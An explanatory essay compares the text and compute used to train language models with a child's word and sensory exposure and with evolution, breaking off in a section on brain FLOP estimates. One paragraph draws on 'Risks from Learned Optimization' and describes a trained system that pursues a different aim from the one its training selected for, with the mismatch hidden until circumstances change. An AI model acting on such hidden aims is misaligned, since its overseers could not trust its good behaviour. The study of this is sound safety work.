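# Comparing AI training compute and data with evolutionary history and a human lifetime

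## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model acquires its abilities through training on an enormous body of text, rather than from engineers programming them line by line. Researchers who want to understand training often compare it with the growth of a child, who learns to talk, reason and behave over some twenty years, or with the evolution that produced the child's brain.

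The comparison with childhood runs into an awkward fact about quantity. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, as it reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word, so this comes to some 25 trillion words. Children learn language from around 100 million words, a figure that Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, discussed on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026). The model's share is about 250,000 times the child's. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails the frontier models, the most capable of their date, by some months on DeepSeek's own reckoning. But the makers of frontier models seldom publish such figures.)

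The gap may mean that children have far better sample efficiency, so they need much less data to reach a given level of performance. Or children may have a head start, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain before the child heard a word. On that view, the fair counterpart of a training run is evolution, or evolution and childhood together. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rejects the head start as an explanation, while others base a theory of training on it. To judge between the two explanations, one has to know what happens in evolution, childhood and AI training.

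### How engineers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a "weight". These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token. Parameters start out random. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that this makes models different from brains, which start with whole regions already connected to their inputs and outputs.

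The first and usually largest phase is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in DeepSeek's case, as the possible next one. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, its error, or loss, on that token is

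loss = −log *p*

A model with random parameters spreads its bets almost evenly, so *p* is near 1 in 128,000 and the loss is about 11.8 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives the right token an even chance has a loss of 0.7. The training program then works out, for every parameter, how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and in the simplest version the program moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

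new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that keeps each move short. DeepSeek used a learning rate that peaked at 0.0002 and a more elaborate rule for turning the gradient into a move.

Each such adjustment, called a gradient step, uses a whole batch of text at once. Batches are now very large: DeepSeek's grew to 94.4 million tokens, or roughly 70 million words, so a single step used text equal to most of the language a child learns from. At that batch size, training on 33 trillion tokens would take about 350,000 steps. The actual number was higher because the run began with smaller batches.

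Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing text. To turn it into an assistant, engineers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task (hundreds to thousands, by Patel's account), and a program, a person or another model scores them. Gradient steps then make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one model to match them. After release, a model's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer trains it again.

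### How selection and experience change a brain

Natural selection works on genomes, the sets of DNA instructions that organisms inherit. Genomes differ within a species because mutation introduces new variants and sexual reproduction shuffles them. Variants that lead their carriers to leave more surviving offspring become more common, because the offspring inherit them.

To illustrate the pace of natural selection, suppose each individual has one copy of some gene, and carriers of a new variant leave 1 percent more offspring than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. If 1 individual in 1,000 has the variant today, half the population will have it after about 700 generations, or more than 17,000 years at 25 years per generation. This assumes the variant survives, but chance often eliminates a rare variant, even a useful one.

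Selection acts on the brain only indirectly. The genome guides the growth of cells, the cells form a brain, the brain produces behaviour, and the behaviour affects how many offspring survive. Very little of what a brain learns passes back into the genome, so a woman who learns Portuguese does not have children who know Portuguese from birth.

Within-lifetime learning is the change that experience makes to one animal's brain between birth and death. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, and activity strengthens some synapses, weakens others, and adds or removes a few. The genome supplies the starting arrangement and the rules by which experience alters it. Psychologists and statisticians would say that the newborn has a prior, a disposition to expect and do certain things before it has seen any data. Brains also keep learning while they are in use. A person learns from a conversation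 while holding it, and *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human), likens a mind without this constant updating to an amnesiac.

### Two loops and two mappings

Animals learn in two nested loops. The outer loop is the slow process that shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the much faster learning that the learner then does. Within a single generation, the animals of a species collectively take many billions of learning steps, according to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

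Language models also have an outer and an inner loop. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, by placing a few worked examples in its input. The model might receive several English sentences with their French translations, then supply the French for a new English sentence. On a simpler task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply in larger models. The models' parameters did not change during these tests. Brown and colleagues called this inner loop in-context learning, with pretraining as the outer loop. They deliberately left open whether the model was learning something new from the examples or recognising a pattern it had met in training.

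*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) stresses that the inner loop can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, way of updating and biases. An outer loop that needs trillions of tokens might therefore still produce an inner loop that learns from a handful.

Biology has two levels, selection and lifetime learning, while AI has three: engineers design the training program, the program trains the model, and the model adapts to its input. This makes the comparison difficult, because the two biological levels can be matched to the three AI levels in more than one way.

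| In biology | If training corresponds to evolution | If training corresponds to a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection over generations | Training | The engineers' design work |
| The genome | The trained parameters | The engineers' code |
| Birth | The trained model before any input | The untrained model, with random parameters |
| Learning within one lifetime | In-context learning | Training |
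| The adult | The model as its input has shaped it | The trained model |

Buckman explicitly states the mapping in the middle column in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, and the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) argue for a version of it in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*. The right-hand column follows *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where the engineers take over evolution's role entirely.

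Neither comparison fits exactly. If training corresponds to evolution, a newly trained model is like a newborn that can already write software and discuss law, which Buckman concedes is odd. If training corresponds to a human lifetime, the model is like an adult who mostly stops learning once training ends, and in-context learning has no separate counterpart.

Some people in the field don't choose between evolution and a human lifetime. In his interview with Patel, Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects to the comparison with evolution. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy describes training as imitating humans through what they have put on the internet, and says the results are closer to ghosts than to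 animals.

The choice matters for AI risk because upbringing has a better record than evolution at passing on aims. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, yet it produced people who want food, sex, company and status, and who use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to warn that an outer process that selects for one objective can produce a system that pursues another, and that the mismatch may stay hidden until circumstances change. For instance, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores will be the same either way. The difference will show only when the doors are another colour. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy and do not expect it to withstand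 intense scrutiny. Upbringing is not fully reliable either, but parents and teachers often do pass on honesty, a faith or a dislike of cruelty, and the children come to hold these values for their own sake. So a person who thinks of training as upbringing has some reason to trust in good examples and correction, while a person who thinks of it as evolution has reason to worry that a well-behaved model's aims merely coincided with what its training rewarded. However, children are born with an evolved readiness to care what adults think of them, which a model starting from random parameters lacks.

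### Four quantities and a scale to put them on

"Scale" can mean several things here, so a training run could be close to childhood by one measure and to evolution by another.

Data is what the learner takes in. For a model this means tokens, and for a child it means words or everything that reaches the senses. Evolution's data is harder to define. Operations are the arithmetic done during learning. For computers the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Neurons do not do arithmetic in this sense, so any figure for a brain depends on a judgement about how much computation would do the same work. Steps are the individual changes to the learner, which may be gradient steps, generations of selection or alterations of synapses. Stored information is what the parameters, genome or synapses hold at the end, and it can be measured in bits or bytes.

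These quantities differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten. A hundred million is 10^8, a 1 followed by eight zeros, and a hundred billion is 10^11, which is three orders of magnitude larger. On a logarithmic scale, each order takes up the same length, so equal distances represent equal ratios.

The choice of scale can change which quantities look close together. Frank (2023) gives the training data of GPT-3 as 5 × 10^11 tokens. On a ruler one metre long, with zero at one end and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens at the other, GPT-3 is 1.5 centimetres from zero and the child's 100 million words are three thousandths of a millimetre from it, so GPT-3 looks close to the child. On a logarithmic ruler with one centimetre for each order of magnitude, the child is at 8, GPT-3 at 11.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 13.5, so GPT-3 is closer to the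 larger model. Both rulers are accurate, but the first shows how much more text there was and the second shows how many times more. The difference between a word and a token shifts these marks by only about a millimetre on the logarithmic ruler.

Logarithmic scales also suit these estimates because researchers make them mostly by multiplying. For instance, the number of operations in a childhood is a rate per second times a number of seconds. The errors multiply too, so if one factor might be wrong by ten times in either direction and another by a hundred times, their product might be wrong by a thousand times in either direction, a range of six orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, error alone could explain a gap of two orders of magnitude between a training run and a childhood, but a gap of ten would be too large.

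## Words a child hears and tokens a model is trained on

The figure of 100 million words for a child rests largely on one set of recordings. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2023) made it the training data limit for BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. They derived it from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who recorded the daily lives of 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area.

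### How researchers count a child's words

Parents in the Denver study recorded their children, who were between two months and four years old, one day a month. They switched on a small recorder when the child woke and put it in a front pocket of the child's clothes. It ran for about 12 hours, at home, in the playground or at the grocery store. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 38,556 hours of sound from 3,213 days.

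Transcribing that much audio by hand was impractical. Hart and Risley, whose 1995 study of 42 families shaped the field, had needed four years to transcribe and analyse about 1,300 hours. In Denver, a program called LENA (Language Environment Analysis) counted the words instead. It divides a recording into segments and labels each as a man, a woman, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping voices, television, noise or silence. In the clear adult speech, it distinguishes consonants from vowels, and a statistical formula uses these to estimate the number of words without identifying them.

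In 70 hours of recordings, LENA's word count was on average 2 percent below that of human transcribers. It is much less accurate at labelling individual stretches, with success rates of 68 to 82 percent for the adults and the child. The totals are more reliable than the labels because the formula is tuned to be accurate on average. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* reports a correlation of 0.73 between automatic and human word counts in Mandarin.

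The Denver children were within earshot of about 12,300 adult words in a 12-hour day. Getting from there to a whole childhood takes two multiplications:

12,300 words × 365 days ≈ 4.5 million words a year

4.5 million words × 13 years ≈ 58 million words

This assumes that teenagers hear language at the rate toddlers do. The recordings partly support this, since the daily count hardly changed between five months and four years, but they stop before school and reading begin. To allow for differences between children, Warstadt and colleagues used a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12. They rounded this up to 100 million, so the familiar figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

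Extrapolating from short recordings can produce large errors. Hart and Risley recorded one hour a month and scaled the word counts up to a 14-hour day. They concluded that by age four, children on public assistance had heard 30 million fewer words than the children of professionals. But they had mostly recorded in the early evening, when families talk a lot. The Denver researchers, who counted words over whole days and compared less extreme groups, put the gap between the children of the most and least educated mothers at about 4 million words. They found a gap of 30 million only between the most and least talkative 2 percent of families.

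### How much children differ

A single day's word count is a poor estimate of how many words a family's child usually hears. In Denver, counts for the same family taken a month apart correlated at only 0.44. Children whose mothers had finished college heard about 14,800 words a day, and the rest heard about 12,000.

The differences are larger for speech addressed to the child, which LENA does not separate from speech the child overhears. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of child-directed speech can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Bergelson (2019) pooled day-long recordings and found more child-directed speech in homes where the mother had more education. It also made up a larger share of what older children heard, because they heard less talk between adults.

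The densest recordings so far come from Princeton. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded video and audio in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 960 days. Automatic transcripts contained between 6 and 27 million words for each of eight infants. One infant, whom the researchers call Coral, heard roughly 10 million words a year, more than twice the Denver average. Part of that difference may come from the method, since LENA counted only clear adult speech while the Princeton team extracted all speech around the child.

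The total also depends on the age at which counting stops. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses 13, when children have mastered their native language. But according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023), children firmly grasp word order, the main parts of speech and the core rules for word endings before they turn three, with a vocabulary of at most about 1,000 words. By age three, a child has heard about 13.5 million words at the Denver rate, or 30 million at Coral's.

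For grammar, three is a sensible place to stop. But a three-year-old cannot summarise a contract, and a language model can, so a comparison of general ability needs an older person and a larger count. Patel counts to adulthood and includes reading, starting from 2,000 words an hour heard or seen. With 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, the steps are:

2,000 words × 16 hours = 32,000 words a day

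32,000 words × 365 days ≈ 11.7 million words a year

11.7 million words × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million. The hourly rate is about double what the Denver recorders picked up, and infants are not awake for 16 hours, so the estimate is surely too high for the early years. It is plausible for a teenager who reads and watches videos. Patel also calls the total "tokens", although the rate is in words; 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens.

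### What developers disclose

Google's BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, was trained on about 3.3 billion words, already more than a person encounters in a lifetime. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, and DeepSeek reported 33 trillion in 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published token counts for their strongest models, so any figure for those is an outsider's estimate. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that is right, their token counts could be close to DeepSeek's or several times larger.

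Comparing these figures with a child's requires converting tokens to words. The rule of three quarters of a word per token holds for ordinary English prose. A common word is usually a single token, a rare word takes several, and punctuation marks use up tokens without adding words. Computer code and less common languages tend to need more tokens per word, and Chinese has no spaces between words. For this year's multilingual BabyLM track, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much computer storage the same content takes up in each language. It treats 100 megabytes of English as equal to 105 of Dutch or about 99 of Chinese.

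If DeepSeek's mixture of text averages between half a word and one word per token, its 33 trillion tokens contain between 16.5 and 33 trillion words. This factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

### Why published gaps range from a thousand to a million

The table shows how many times more words a model's training data contains than a person has encountered, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The last row uses 100 trillion tokens, a round figure within Patel's range.

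| Training data | Child to age 3 (13.5 million words) | Child to about 13 (100 million words) | Person to 18, at Patel's rate (210 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 500 billion tokens | 28,000 | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1: 15 trillion tokens | 830,000 | 110,000 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion tokens | 1.8 million | 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Undisclosed frontier model: 100 trillion tokens (estimate) | 5.6 million | 750,000 | 360,000 |

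The ratio of a model's training data to the words a child has heard varies by a factor of 200 depending on the model chosen, and by a factor of about 16 depending on the child's age. Comparing tokens directly with words, as people often do, increases the ratio by a third.

Most published estimates of the gap fit somewhere in this table. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude, which is consistent with a child who hears 100 million words and a model trained on a trillion tokens or fewer. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives four or five, which is about right for GPT-3 compared with a small child. Patel's "close to a million fold" requires a model near the top of his own range, because DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are only 165,000 times his figure of 200 million for a child.

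Other published comparisons are harder to reconcile with the figures they use. Mueller and colleagues keep the figure of 100 million words for a child, describe models trained on "trillions of words", and call the difference five to six orders of magnitude. One trillion words is only four orders of magnitude more than 100 million. Five would take 10 trillion words, which Llama 3.1 just reaches, and six would take 100 trillion. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* understates the difference. It describes a trillion words as 1,000 times what a 13-year-old has experienced, but it is 10,000 times the usual figure of 100 million.

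*Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, calculates that a human learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a little over 5 million words a year, that is about 500 billion words, so the calculation probably refers to a corpus the size of GPT-3's. A child hearing words at the Denver rate would need 5.5 million years to get through DeepSeek's corpus.

### What the counts leave out

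A token count can mean the size of a corpus or the amount of text a model processed, and the two differ when training repeats some text or leaves some out. GPT-3's corpus held 500 billion tokens, but Brown and colleagues trained the model on only 300 billion. They went through Wikipedia more than three times and used less than half of their largest collection of web pages.

The organisers of the BabyLM competition have changed their rules on repeating training data. In the first competition, Warstadt and colleagues let entrants reuse the same 100 million words as often as they liked, partly because, they argued, people replay memories too. Entrants who used more computation tended to score better, which favoured many passes and well-funded teams. Gul and colleagues now cap total exposure at a billion words, or about ten passes over the full corpus. They accept that children may keep learning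 from remembering what they heard, but think it implausible that a child repeats every sentence hundreds of times.

A model trained on synthetic text, which is text written by another model, draws indirectly on everything the other model was trained on, but its own token count doesn't include that data. BabyLM's rules address part of this problem. Text from an outside model counts towards an entrant's limit like any other text. If entrants train on the outside model's full set of probabilities for each next word, which carry much more information than the text alone, they must also count that model's training data.

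Pretraining figures also omit the tokens that a model generates in reinforcement learning, which Patel regards as another kind of synthetic data. The following numbers are invented but not extreme. If a model made 1,000 attempts at each of a million tasks and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would generate 10 trillion tokens, nearly a third of DeepSeek's pretraining corpus.

Children also practise language, which the usual count of words heard leaves out. The Denver two-year-olds made more than 2,000 speech-like sounds a day and took part in about 500 exchanges with adults. Learners also produce inner speech, the silent talking that people do to themselves, which no recorder picks up. LENA's count of adult words also excludes television.

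Reading matters more as children grow older. One 100,000-word book a week adds about 5 million words a year, which would more than double what a child hears at the Denver rate. Even so, a child who did this from age 8 to 18 would gain only some 50 million words. (All these counts also exclude whatever a child sees, hears and touches apart from language.)

Replayed memories could make a bigger difference. Raviv and colleagues trained an artificial learner on the speech each infant heard, day by day in the original order. Coral's learner received about 10 million words a year, but it learned hardly any when it met each day's speech only once. The researchers then added replay, loosely modelled on what brains do during sleep. At the end of each simulated day, the program reviewed speech from that day and earlier ones, favouring the most recent. With 25 to 30 rounds of exposure a day, the learner's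 vocabulary grew at about the child's pace, and further rounds helped little.

That number is the setting that worked well for a piece of software, and nobody has measured how often an infant's brain replays a sentence. But even if a child does get 30 exposures to every word, a childhood of 100 million words becomes 3 billion, and DeepSeek's corpus is still about 8,000 times as large.

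## Whether a child's sensory experience closes the gap

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. A toddler who learns the word "cup" has already drunk from cups and watched people fill them, tip them over and drop them. A language model trained only on text has to learn what a cup is from sentences that mention cups. So perhaps the count of a child's data should include everything that reaches the senses, in which case the child may have had as much data as the model.

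### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, made the best-known calculation of this kind. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, took a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. About 2 million nerve fibres connect the two eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second. (A byte is eight bits, and a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

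16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 5.76 × 10^7 seconds

5.76 × 10^7 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun compared this with the 2 × 10^13 bytes used to train a language model (10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each) and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data.

That lead is much smaller in later versions of the comparison. LeCun (2025) lowered the rate to about 1 byte per fibre per second, and LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, kept that figure. Both give the model 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The child receives about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, about a quarter more. A child would take until about age ten to match a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for the frontier.

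The rate per fibre matters most here, and it is hard to estimate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the maximum capacity of the optic nerve. Each eye has about a million fibres, a strong stimulus can make each one fire 50 times a second, and each firing conveys about 2 bits. That gives a maximum of 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, per fibre per second, which is close to LeCun's original figure.

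Ordinary viewing produces much less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a study in which Koch and colleagues recorded from seven types of guinea pig retinal cell whose fibres form the optic nerve. Koch and colleagues estimated that the whole guinea pig retina sends 875,000 bits a second. At the same rate per cell, a human retina with a million of these cells would send roughly 10^7 bits a second. That is a little over 1 byte a second per fibre, which agrees with LeCun's revised figure.

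*The restless brain* gives even lower numbers, with 10^6 bits a second leaving the retina and only 10^4 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun described the original 10^15 bytes as information that had reached the visual cortex. At 10^4 bits a second, the cortex would have received 72 gigabytes in four years, about 16,000 times less.

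### One childhood at three rates

The point of measurement makes an even larger difference over a whole childhood. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 3.8 × 10^8 seconds by age 18. The table multiplies this by three data rates and compares the totals with DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes at LeCun's 3 bytes per token.

| What the rate describes | Bits per second | Total over 18 years | Compared with DeepSeek's corpus |
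|---|---|---|---|
| What the senses gather | 10^9 | 3.8 × 10^17 bits (48,000 terabytes) | 480 times as large |
| What the optic nerve carries | 10^7 | 3.8 × 10^15 bits (475 terabytes) | 5 times as large |
| What behaviour expresses | 10 | 3.8 × 10^9 bits (475 megabytes) | 200,000 times smaller |

The totals differ by eight orders of magnitude because the rates describe different things.

The rate of 10^9 bits a second comes from the cells in the eye that detect light. Researchers measure such a cell by showing it the same stimulus many times, counting whatever varies between showings as noise and the rest as signal. By this method, one cone, the type of cell used in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9. But the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye, so most of those bits never reach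 the brain.

The rate of 10 bits a second describes what people do. An expert typist copies about two words a second, at five characters a word, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that only differences that change the outcome count, so the choice of key matters but the force of the keypress does not. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks quite unlike typing. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits works out at 5 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second.

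Zheng and Meister apply the low rate to learning too. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. To address what the brain might also learn from things a person never consciously notices, they cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if the kittens learned the new pattern perfectly, they learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of anywhere in 180, which amounts to log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

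This answer works for the angles of edges, but a child also learns what hundreds of particular faces and rooms look like, and those seem hard to fit into a few bits. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it also included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Sauerbrei still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar likewise use the low rate only for language, reading and deliberate choice, which are also the things a language model imitates.

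The optic nerve is probably the fairest place to count, because it carries what reaches the brain, much as a corpus is what reaches the model. The behavioural rate is closer to what a person uses, and nobody counts only the part of a corpus that a model uses. Even at the optic nerve, the figure for the eye measures information while the figure for the text measures storage space. If English carries 1 bit of information per character, a four-character token holds 4 bits, rather than the 24 it takes to store. Measured by information, the child's total is nearly 30 times DeepSeek's corpus instead of 5 times.

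### From bits to tokens

By this count, the child takes in far more data than the model. Patel reaches the opposite result, estimating that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood, including sensory input. DeepSeek's corpus is 330 times as large as 100 billion tokens. But at 24 bits per token, the optic nerve's 3.8 × 10^15 bits equal about 160 trillion tokens, far more than Patel's estimate for all the senses.

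Patel does not show how he arrived at his range, but 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on how artificial networks differ from brains, estimates that an image or a piece of video or sound contains a few hundred or a thousand tokens. Patel's total is therefore roughly what a model would receive from one picture for each waking second of the child's life. The optic nerve count implies about 420,000 tokens a second.

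Other assumptions give totals in between. At 24 pictures a second, the rate of cinema film, and 1,000 tokens per picture, the child's life comes to 9 trillion tokens, or about a quarter of DeepSeek's corpus. The second eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene. The counts differ in how much fine detail they include from each moment, and in whether they include moments that look almost exactly like the one before.

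### How much of the stream is repetition

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses the raw rate as meaningless because sensory input is so predictable. Someone sitting at a computer screen receives ten million bits every second, but nearly all of them repeat the previous second's input. Small models also learn to handle images easily, according to the essay. In systems that generate images from text, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that produces the image.

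LeCun agrees that video is more redundant than text but considers this an advantage. As Le (2025) summarises his point in *Model Distillation*, self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of learning, a system predicts one part of its data from another, as a language model does in pretraining. That would be impossible with pure static, where no part can be predicted from another.

LeCun is right about that, but it only explains why a child can learn from what it sees. Some bytes are still more useful than others. A child who already expects a dropped spoon to fall learns little from seeing one fall again. LeCun's own method for learning from video, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, it discards noise that it could never predict. If a good learner should ignore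 most of the bytes, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much it had to learn from.

Image compression gives some idea of how much visual data can be discarded. Xie and Alanwar report that the PNG format, which preserves every pixel, reduced patches of photographs to 59 percent of their size, and a language model reduced them to 43 percent. But a system that keeps only a caption and a coarse encoding of the picture can redraw a realistic version from 0.003 bits per pixel, an 8,000-fold reduction from the 24 bits of an uncompressed colour pixel.

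Most of the information in a photograph is therefore fine detail, such as the exact texture of a carpet, that is unpredictable and rarely needed. A child receives more data than any published corpus contains if that detail is counted, and roughly Patel's number if it is left out. Leaving it out seems better for comparing the abilities people usually compare, such as language and reasoning, though a robot that has to pick a sock up off the carpet may need more of it.

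### What blind and deaf people show

Patel also argues that sensory data cannot be what makes humans smart, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they may lack abilities tied to the missing sense.

Counting the bits makes this argument look weaker at first. Zimmermann's estimate from the 1980s, which Xie and Alanwar cite, puts vision at 10^7 bits a second, touch at 10^6, hearing and smell at 10^5 each, and taste at 10^3. Blindness removes about nine tenths of the total, but the other senses still supply about 57 terabytes over 18 years, more than half the size of DeepSeek's corpus. A defender of the sensory count could argue that this is enough data for blind people.

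But the same figures make bits look like a bad measure of what matters. A deaf and blind person receives more than 90 percent of the bits that a hearing blind person does, because most of those bits come from touch. Yet a blind child who also loses hearing loses access to speech, which matters far more than a drop of less than 10 percent in bits would suggest.

Research on people born blind mostly supports Patel. In the studies that Xie and Alanwar review, blind people's judgments of the shape, texture and size of animals largely agreed with those of sighted people, and the two groups differed most on colour. Blind and sighted adults also had the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. The blind participants had learned much of this from language, so a modest number of words had replaced a great deal of visual experience. Parts of the cortex that normally serve vision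 also process sentences in people born blind. However, these studies tested what people knew, not how quickly they had learned it. They show that people can learn these things without vision, but sight may still help children who have it.

The evidence on deafness is more mixed, and it suggests that any deficits come from a lack of language rather than a lack of sound. Deaf people who sign use the same brain regions for signing that hearing people use for speech. But in Nicaragua, deaf children at a newly expanded school created a sign language within two cohorts, and adults who had learned only its early form as children did worse on false-belief tests, which involve predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* claims more broadly that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability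 to solve unfamiliar problems. For deaf people, late or limited access to a full language could explain the difference.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent. The low word count is uncertain, because signed sentences are language too, and a deaf child of signing parents may see a great many of them.

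Deafblindness would be the best test, but it is hard to interpret. Helen Keller, the most famous case, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and later learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Few people are deafblind from birth, and common causes such as CHARGE syndrome or rubella in pregnancy can also affect the brain. If such a child struggles, the missing sensory data may not be the reason. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who lack either sight or hearing than for people who lack both.

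### What models see and hear

A comparison that counts a child's visual input should also count a model's. Many frontier models now train on images, and some on sound and video, which a count of text tokens leaves out. LeCun's 2026 lecture also covers V-JEPA 2, a research model trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old and over nine times those of an 18-year-old. At the 2 million bytes a second that LeCun now assumes for a child's eyes, that video comes to 7.2 × 10^15 bytes.

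Its predecessor, V-JEPA, learned some intuitive physics from video, but LeCun points out in the same lecture that AI still cannot clear a dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do. More hours of video have not been enough. But internet video may be a poor substitute for a child's experience, because a child can pick up a cup and see what happens.

How far the senses close the gap also depends on the ability. Years of handling objects probably explain much of why a child needs so few examples to learn the word "cup". They help much less with contract law or a programming language, which people learn mostly through words. For those subjects, the model's corpus is still at least tens of thousands of times as large as everything the person has heard and read.

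## Operations in a human lifetime and in a training run

A childhood and a training run differ much less in the number of operations than in the number of words. The model's operations can be counted with simple arithmetic, but the child's count involves a lot of guesswork about how many operations it would take to match what neurons do.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the number.

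### From neurons to FLOP/s

One method counts events at synapses. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses. The average neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

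Some older estimates assumed that each neuron spikes 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Converting these events to FLOP requires an estimate of how much computation each one represents. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a computer can imitate with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP, which allows for details such as the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the estimate for the brain is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

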